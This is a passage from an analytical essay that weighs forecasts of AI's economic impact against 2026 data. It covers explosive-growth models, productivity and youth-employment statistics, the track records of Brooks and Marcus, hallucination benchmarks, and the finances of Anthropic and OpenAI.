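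Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes. It works well if AI affects a twentieth of the economy, but it is little use for estimating the effects of an AI that could do nearly every job.

### Growth of 30% a year

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who worked at Epoch AI, examined that second case in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% within a year, about ten times the usual rate. They assumed that AI could replace human workers in most or all tasks, which no chatbot of 2023 could do, and gave three arguments that explosive growth might follow.

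Their main argument is that labour is the one important input to the economy that nobody can increase by investing. A company can spend its profits on more machines, but not on more people. If AI can do people's work, it can buy more workers too. In a simplified model, output is

Y = A × Kᵇ

where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers, A is the level of technology, and b says how much output grows when K does. Some of the output pays for research, which raises A. Research keeps getting harder, but on existing estimates for the US economy it still contributes enough that growth speeds up without limit whenever

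b + 0.32 > 1

So b needs to be only slightly above 0.68. If doubling every machine and worker doubles output, then b is 1, well above that.

Growth could also be explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that this requires

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the computing equipment and electricity for an AI that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Assuming that such an AI needs as much computation as a human brain, and taking a middling estimate of what a brain does, they put c at about $15,000. The condition then holds if s is at least 20%, which is ordinary for a rich country. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, c is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They thought falling hardware prices would probably solve this within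 10 or 20 years. They left out the cost of robot bodies, which many jobs would require.

Their remaining argument allows for some tasks that AI never learns. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people and the rest become practically free, people can all move to the tasks that remain, and output is multiplied by

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the others. If a tenth of tasks still need people and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. If a quarter of tasks still need people and ρ is −2, output rises eightfold. Even an eightfold rise counts as explosive if it happens within about eight years, but not if it takes thirty years.

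Erdil and Besiroglu then went through nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Their main reply | Will it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains would tempt countries to break ranks, and training gets cheaper every year | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use | Unlikely |
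| Some tasks will take far longer to automate than others | A delay of more than 30 or 40 years is implausible | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to work unsupervised | This matters only if a large share of tasks still needs people | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | More AI workers would raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past measurement errors were small | Unlikely |
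| People will prefer goods and services from other people | The preference would have to be very strong and cover a lot of the economy | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics set limits | The economy is nowhere near them | Very unlikely |

On regulation, they pointed out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out of the country anyway, and the government had given up the bans by the 1840s.

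Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that any estimate below 20% would be unreasonably low. The odds can be even although individual objections are rated "unlikely", because the chance that at least one is right is higher than the chance for any single objection. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of being right, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers the combined chance.

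The objection about slow automation seems the strongest, because a robot that can fix a boiler may arrive decades after a program that can write a contract. Erdil and Besiroglu also found it more compelling than most of the others, and cited the difficulty of general-purpose robotics as one plausible cause of a long delay. They admitted that they were extending economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss explosive growth, but it is of very little use for predicting what GPT-4 or its immediate successors would do for the economy.

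### The economists who expected slow change

In May 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics in London and CEPR, a network of economists, surveyed a panel of European economists. Most thought AI would raise world growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the next decade, from about 4% before, and most expected little effect on employment in rich countries. Economists who chose the same growth range could still have disagreed considerably, because it covers both Goldman's extra 7% of world output, if spread over ten years, and an increase too small to notice.

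Krugman expected delay because factories had taken decades to reorganise around the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had criticised the use of GPT-4's exam scores, later developed this idea into a general account of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, innovation turns these into products, and adoption is the decision by people and firms to use them. Each process has its own speed limit, so they expected the large economic effects to take decades even if invention was fast.

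They used "normal" to mean that people would remain in control of AI and that its effects would depend as much on institutions as on the machines. They also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word did not mean unimportant. They rejected the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent.

By November 2026 they had changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption.

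Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Many sceptics stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing could also become faster and more efficient. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

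Erdil and Besiroglu think that the more capable AI becomes, the more easily it will find ways around such obstacles. This is probably the main point on which the two sides disagree. AI can write the application for a drug trial in an afternoon, and might one day predict the results well enough to make some trials unnecessary, but until then doctors still have to wait to see whether patients improve.

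### Output per hour in 2026

US output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is well above the 1.3% average for the decade before ChatGPT, but at the low end of the range for the past two years, so it is not a sign that productivity growth is accelerating.

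Productivity grew much faster in the latest quarter than over the year as a whole. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the increase as an annual rate, meaning how much productivity would rise if it kept growing at that pace for a year. For the yearly figure to be 2.1%, the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6%. Quarterly figures often vary this much, so someone could choose a quarter to support the claim that AI was raising productivity, or the claim that it wasn't. In manufacturing, productivity rose at a rate of just 0.3%.

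Nobody knows how much of the difference between 2.1% and 1.3% productivity growth is due to AI. Productivity also grows faster when firms invest more or workers move to better jobs, and national statistics don't separate these causes. If AI caused the whole difference, it would be adding about 0.8 percentage points a year, roughly half of Goldman's original estimate and 12 times Acemoglu's.

Goldman's 2023 forecast can't yet be tested against the figures, because its ten-year period starts only when half of businesses have adopted AI. Without a fixed starting date, the forecast is hard to prove wrong. The bank's later version is easier to test, because finding no effect by the end of the decade would count against it.

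Acemoglu's forecast is nearly impossible to confirm, since an effect of less than 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the data. It would be easier to refute, because his figure would clearly be too low if total factor productivity (TFP) grew much faster than usual until 2034, and fastest in the industries that used the most AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes TFP separately from output per hour, and its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 covers only the first full year after his working paper appeared.

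Explosive growth depends on AI that can do almost any job, so ordinary growth in 2026 isn't evidence that it won't happen. The slow-change view has matched events so far, but every forecast in this section allowed for little change in the first few years. Only people who expected a boom or mass unemployment within three years of ChatGPT's release have already been proved wrong.

### Young workers

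Effects on jobs might show up earlier among young people, because a company can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone. Beginners gained the most from AI in the workplace trials, but the trials did not show whether employers would want more beginners or fewer.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. Similarly, the Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total employment had not discernibly fallen.

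Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible for the decline.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because labour markets differ between countries and employment can hold steady while hiring falls. It is harder to isolate the effect of AI, because exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways besides exposure. They are mostly office jobs, and many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. In a comparison of exposed jobs with the rest, the end of that hiring boom can easily look like an effect of AI.

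The American gap is large enough to take seriously, and it fits the prediction that AI would affect office work first. If AI is the main cause, the gap should persist after hiring recovers elsewhere and be widest at the companies that use AI most. If the hiring boom and its end caused the gap, it should close as employers start recruiting again.

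## Brooks and Marcus on the prospect of disappointment

Some people expected chatbots to disappoint because earlier kinds of AI had. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, was among the firmest doubters on IEEE Spectrum's scorecard. He called language models overhyped because he had heard people announce human-level AI many times before. Gary Marcus, who had written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, doubted that chatbots would ever earn what investors expected. These doubts were independent, so either man could be right even if the other was wrong.

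### Brooks's list of earlier enthusiasms

In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (March 2023), Brooks named about 25 ideas that people had once taken as signs that human-level AI was imminent, including the search algorithms of the 1960s, expert systems, the chess computer Deep Blue and three generations of self-driving cars. He wrote that none lived up to its early hype but almost all had a lasting effect, usually not the one people had imagined. He expected much the same of ChatGPT and similar models, which he thought would bring valuable tools and a lot of damaging misuse.

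Brooks thought people kept making this mistake because they infer general competence from one good performance, which works far better for people than for machines. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point about the bar exam. ChatGPT could write witty and plausible prose, but when someone said that a table didn't fit in a car because "it" was too small, ChatGPT answered that the table was too small and agreed that a smaller car could help.

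Brooks (2025) gives two examples from medicine. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the television quiz Jeopardy, and the company hoped to offer doctors an assistant based on it in as little as 18 months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Radiologists now use deep learning, but Brooks says we need more radiologists than ever.

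Brooks didn't put a probability on the pattern continuing, but Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough one. If something has happened s times in n attempts, the rule puts the chance of its happening next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in 25 attempts, the rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1/27 chance of success, or about 4%. This assumes that the attempts are all alike, which is doubtful. Language models use two earlier items on the list, backpropagation (a method of training neural networks) and deep learning, and those two look more like parts of an unfinished technology than like failures. Also, any technology that eventually works will have a record of only failures until it first succeeds.

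Brooks saw this problem himself. He quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that people tend to overrate a new subject and then, in reaction, undervalue it, and wondered whether he was "just pattern matching". The history he recounts is a good reason to distrust anyone's date for AGI, but it doesn't support his more specific claim that these models "cannot reason" and have no model of the world. Later experiments and proofs have made that claim very hard to defend. He also repeated a rumour that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters, though OpenAI had disclosed no figure.

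### Nine predictions for 2030

The essay ends with nine predictions for the years up to 2030, so the marks below are provisional. Brooks publishes a scorecard every January, but in it he grades a different set of predictions, from 2018, so these marks are not his. His scorecards do contain evidence on some of the nine predictions.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Wikipedia becomes the standard authority on just about everything | Undecided, and he gave no test for it |
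| 2. Any application that people can rely on has to be tightly "boxed in", which severely limits its creativity | Right about the box, wrong about creativity |
| 3. Creative applications still fail horribly at times, and arguably steal from artists | Right that people would dispute the copying |
| 4. No viable robotics application makes serious use of these models | Right so far |
| 5. It gets easier to build software that resembles existing software | Right |
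| 6. Confusion over copyright in code creates business for companies that certify it | Undecided |
| 7. People build surprising things, good and bad, that nobody has yet thought of | Right, but hard to get wrong |
| 8. Deliberate misinformation drowns out expertise | Undecided, and he gave no measure |
| 9. New categories of pornography appear | Undecided, since deepfake pornography is older than the essay |

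Brooks's fifth prediction is his best. It describes almost exactly the kind of routine task that Copilot had sped up in GitHub's experiment. Brooks had seen why an unreliable tool could still help a programmer. He recalled Greg Brockman of OpenAI saying that an early GPT only had to suggest roughly the right software library, and Brockman could do the rest himself.

In his second, more interesting prediction, Brooks uses "box" to mean extra machinery that restricts or checks what a model can do. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) credits such machinery with the rapid improvement of coding assistants, and also mentions the links to sources that Google's Gemini now provides. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports half of his claim, since the proof-checker Lean was a very strict box. But Lean didn't make the work less creative, and probably made it more so, since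 a model can try odd ideas when a reliable checker rejects the bad ones.

Brooks had also written that GPTs, however large, would never produce anything original by themselves, and that any originality would come from "some other sort of engine" attached to them. Brooks or LeCun could reply that Lean and the mathematician were that engine. But Lean only checked steps, so unless the mathematician supplied every idea, some of the originality came from the model.

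Brooks is well informed about robots but not neutral, because he has founded several robot companies and runs one now. In his January 2026 scorecard, he wrote that makers of humanoid robots had not shown them doing any practical work, and that people secretly or openly steered the robots whenever the robots handled objects at live demonstrations. He quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which several makers admitted that humanoid robots were overhyped.

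Some early evidence supports the eighth prediction. Brooks mentions a science fiction magazine whose submissions rose almost a hundredfold in a few months, mostly because people sent in stories written by chatbots. The editor could still pick out the human ones, but the extra submissions gave him much more work. On the third prediction, Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, cites a US appeals court's copyright decision that he thinks undermined the AI companies.

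### How far to trust his record

Brooks's record on his 2018 predictions is good so far. Brooks (2024) lists dates that carmakers and others announced in 2017 for self-driving cars. Seventeen of those dates had passed by 2024, and he had been right to doubt all of them. He had also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published the main idea. Language models fit the predicted dates, and the transformer, the main idea behind them, was published in 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the big thing would be.

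Brooks mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes before that year, so it holds even if the event never happens. Brooks (2026) acknowledges this in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he says he expects to mark his forecast of a Mars colony no earlier than 2036 as "not wrong", although he now thinks it was wildly optimistic. His record is therefore good evidence that deployment tends to be slower than companies promise, but it doesn't show much about whether he would recognise something that was moving fast.

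Brooks was less accurate in predicting the mood. In January 2024 he saw signs that hype about language models might already have peaked, and he told readers to prepare for a possible "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. Two years later he wrote that popular hype was at its peak.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks explains why people misjudge how long technology takes. He says research ideas take 10 to 20 years to mature, while hype can appear within months. Even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and reshaping the economy takes more than 50. When a reader suggested that these periods might be shrinking, Brooks replied that everyone mistakenly thinks "this time is different". But ChatGPT reached a billion people in under four years, so his figure for software is clearly wrong if it refers to how soon people start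 using it. It may still be right about how long businesses take to reorganise their work around a program, which was Krugman's point about the electric motor.

### Gartner's curve

The consultancy Gartner charts this kind of history in its "hype cycle", which plots expectations of a technology against time. Expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In the 2023 edition, Gartner placed generative AI almost at the peak and about to fall, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing. This placement implied that people expected too much too soon, but also that the technology would probably prove useful later.

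The curve gives no date for the fall and no measure of its depth, so it is hard to score. Gartner's 2022 edition allows a small test, because it placed foundation models, which include large language models, near the peak in August 2022, months before ChatGPT. Expectations then rose enormously, so the placement was much too early. The same chart put code generation at the bottom of the curve, but programming became one of the main things customers pay for.

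Troughs are also too easy to find. ChatGPT lost users in July 2023, and articles about the end of the AI craze soon followed. A year later, *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) described the mood souring again. Either of these dips, or the fall in AI shares in late 2026, could be the trough Gartner meant. The curve also fits only the technologies that recover, so it can't be used to predict which ones will. Brooks's example of one that didn't is Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through airless tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, whose developers have all shut down.

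### Marcus's question

Marcus made a prediction about money, which is easier to check. In August 2023 Marcus, in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Investors valued AI companies as if they would serve trillion-dollar markets, but rumour put the revenue of the whole field in the hundreds of millions.
2. Most of that revenue came from help with programming and from writing text, which could not justify such valuations.
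3. Other customers would lose heart, because the models made things up. A judge had already reprimanded a lawyer who used ChatGPT for research.
4. There was no good reason to expect a solution soon. Marcus had been complaining about the problem for 22 years.
5. So the boom might end fairly quickly, and even OpenAI might struggle to justify its $29 billion valuation.

He also worried that governments were basing policy on unrealistic expectations of generative AI. The United States was restricting China's access to chips and moving slowly on consumer protection, partly because officials assumed that the technology would change the world.

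Eleven days later, in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, Marcus added an S&P Global survey in which 28% of respondents had an AI project running company-wide, while 31% were still at the trial stage. He took this as a sign of trouble. The early spread of a useful technology could equally well have produced these figures, and in hindsight that is the better reading.

Marcus allowed that revenue might grow a thousandfold but called this "mighty speculative". Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). OpenAI therefore took in about $10 billion, and the two companies together were earning about $108 billion a year. If the "hundreds of millions" that the whole field earned when Marcus made his comment meant $300 million, these two companies alone now earn 360 times as much.

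People did pay for generative AI, so it was not a dud in that sense. Some of Marcus's other forecasts were better. He soon added that OpenAI would lose its lead because its rivals used much the same methods and data, and that price wars would follow. Both happened. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, repeats these points and concedes that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". His short-term forecasts have also been decent by his own grading, with 16 of his 17 most confident predictions for 2025 coming true.

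### Hallucination in late 2026

Marcus was right that nobody would solve hallucination soon. But the best-known figures for it are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience and lets them decline to answer. It defines

hallucination rate = wrong guesses / questions not answered correctly

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
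|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

The OpenAI figure comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the right answer, it guessed 59% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. The 59% therefore does not mean that the model gets most things wrong.

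Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 10 of the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and it gives 10 false answers. A second model answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 16 of the other 80. Its rate is 20%, but it gives 16 false answers. A model that refused every question would score 0% and be useless. To know how often a model gives people false answers, we need to know its accuracy as well as its hallucination rate. We also need to know what people ask it, because a model may rarely be wrong about everyday matters but often be wrong about obscure ones.

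The low figures for Google's models still matter because they show that developers can get a model to admit ignorance most of the time. A more cautious model also declines more questions it could have answered, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT, so the difference between companies may partly reflect whether each chose to accept more wrong answers or more unnecessary refusals. That choice matters a good deal to someone using a chatbot for legal research.

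Marcus was wrong to expect customers to leave over hallucination. Many found uses for the models where mistakes are easy to catch, as he had predicted programmers would, and that market turned out to be far larger than he thought. He concluded that a technology with unfixable hallucinations probably wouldn't make "a trillion dollars a year", and the two leading companies, at $108 billion, haven't refuted that.

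### Whether people use it, and whether it pays

OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in November 2023. Most don't pay. 虎嗅, a Chinese business site, reports that ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users on 2 December, about one for every 12 weekly users.

A heavily used product can still lose money, because each answer costs something to produce and each new model costs far more to train. The two leading companies are in very different positions here:

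| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Recent operating loss | $0.7 billion in six months | $13.5 billion in three months |
| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion when it sold shares | $1.25 trillion sought from investors |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, explains that about $72.4 billion of the loss came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can exchange such notes for shares, so the notes become a bigger liability when the company becomes more valuable. Much of the loss therefore resulted from the increase in Anthropic's value.

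Operating costs are a better guide. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the first half of 2026, spending about $1.04 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $2.84 a year earlier. Its revenue had grown fourteenfold. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI spent about $2.35 per dollar of revenue in its latest quarter, and that its loss for those three months exceeds all the operating losses in Anthropic's history.

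Anthropic's main weakness is that it would still owe its bills if its customers left. Usage-based sales, which customers can cut at any time, made up 80% of its revenue. One equipment lease alone commits it to about $125 billion over five years, whether or not anyone uses the equipment.

Whether customers profit from chatbots is a separate question. More than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. Companies don't usually keep spending that much on something useless. But the programmers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a customer's willingness to pay is weaker evidence than a measured saving. Marcus points to studies that found no return on investment, and to companies that rehired people after boasting that AI had replaced them.

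### Whether the shares cost too much

Share prices depend on a company's future earnings, so even a profitable company with a good product can be a terrible investment. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation paid about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and investors then pay 25 times profit for the shares, the company would be worth 6.25 times its revenue. It would therefore need annual revenue of $240 billion to justify the price, about three and a half times its current rate. That is plausible if Anthropic keeps growing at its recent speed, but not if its growth stalls as OpenAI's did that autumn.

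OpenAI's annualised revenue, an estimate of yearly sales from recent business, was $50 billion at the end of November. It had hardly changed in two months and was almost 20% below the company's target, mainly because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2. OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to reach it. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast in January.

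Investors had been nervous for weeks. In October, Roger McNamee, a veteran technology investor, warned of a dangerous financial bubble in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026). Marcus had discussed the same worry with him before writing the 2023 essay, so McNamee's warning isn't independent support for Marcus's view. By 13 November shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had lost 29% in six months, and those in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had lost 54%. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT turns four, but is the AI boom running out of steam?* (2026) described the sell-off as one sign of a broader reassessment of AI investment.

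On 16 November Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the bubble seemed to have popped, though he wouldn't say whether Anthropic could still sell its shares. Three days later Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press, and fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

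That same day, Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% and the Nasdaq index fell 2.4%, partly because of the news about OpenAI, according to *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026). A hostile Senate hearing for Nvidia's Jensen Huang also contributed. Prices that move this much in three weeks are poor evidence for either side. Marcus was too early in 2023 and probably too early in November, but an investor who buys at 22 times revenue is relying on growth that isn't guaranteed.

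A crash would hurt investors badly and could deprive laboratories of the money they need to train new models, but it wouldn't show that the technology was worthless. In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks cited the writer Cory Doctorow, who contrasted the dot-com crash of 2000, which left many useful things behind, with the cryptocurrency crash, which left little except fraud. Doctorow was pessimistic about how much language models would leave. But a billion people now use them and programmers pay heavily for them, so the dot-com crash looks like the much closer comparison.
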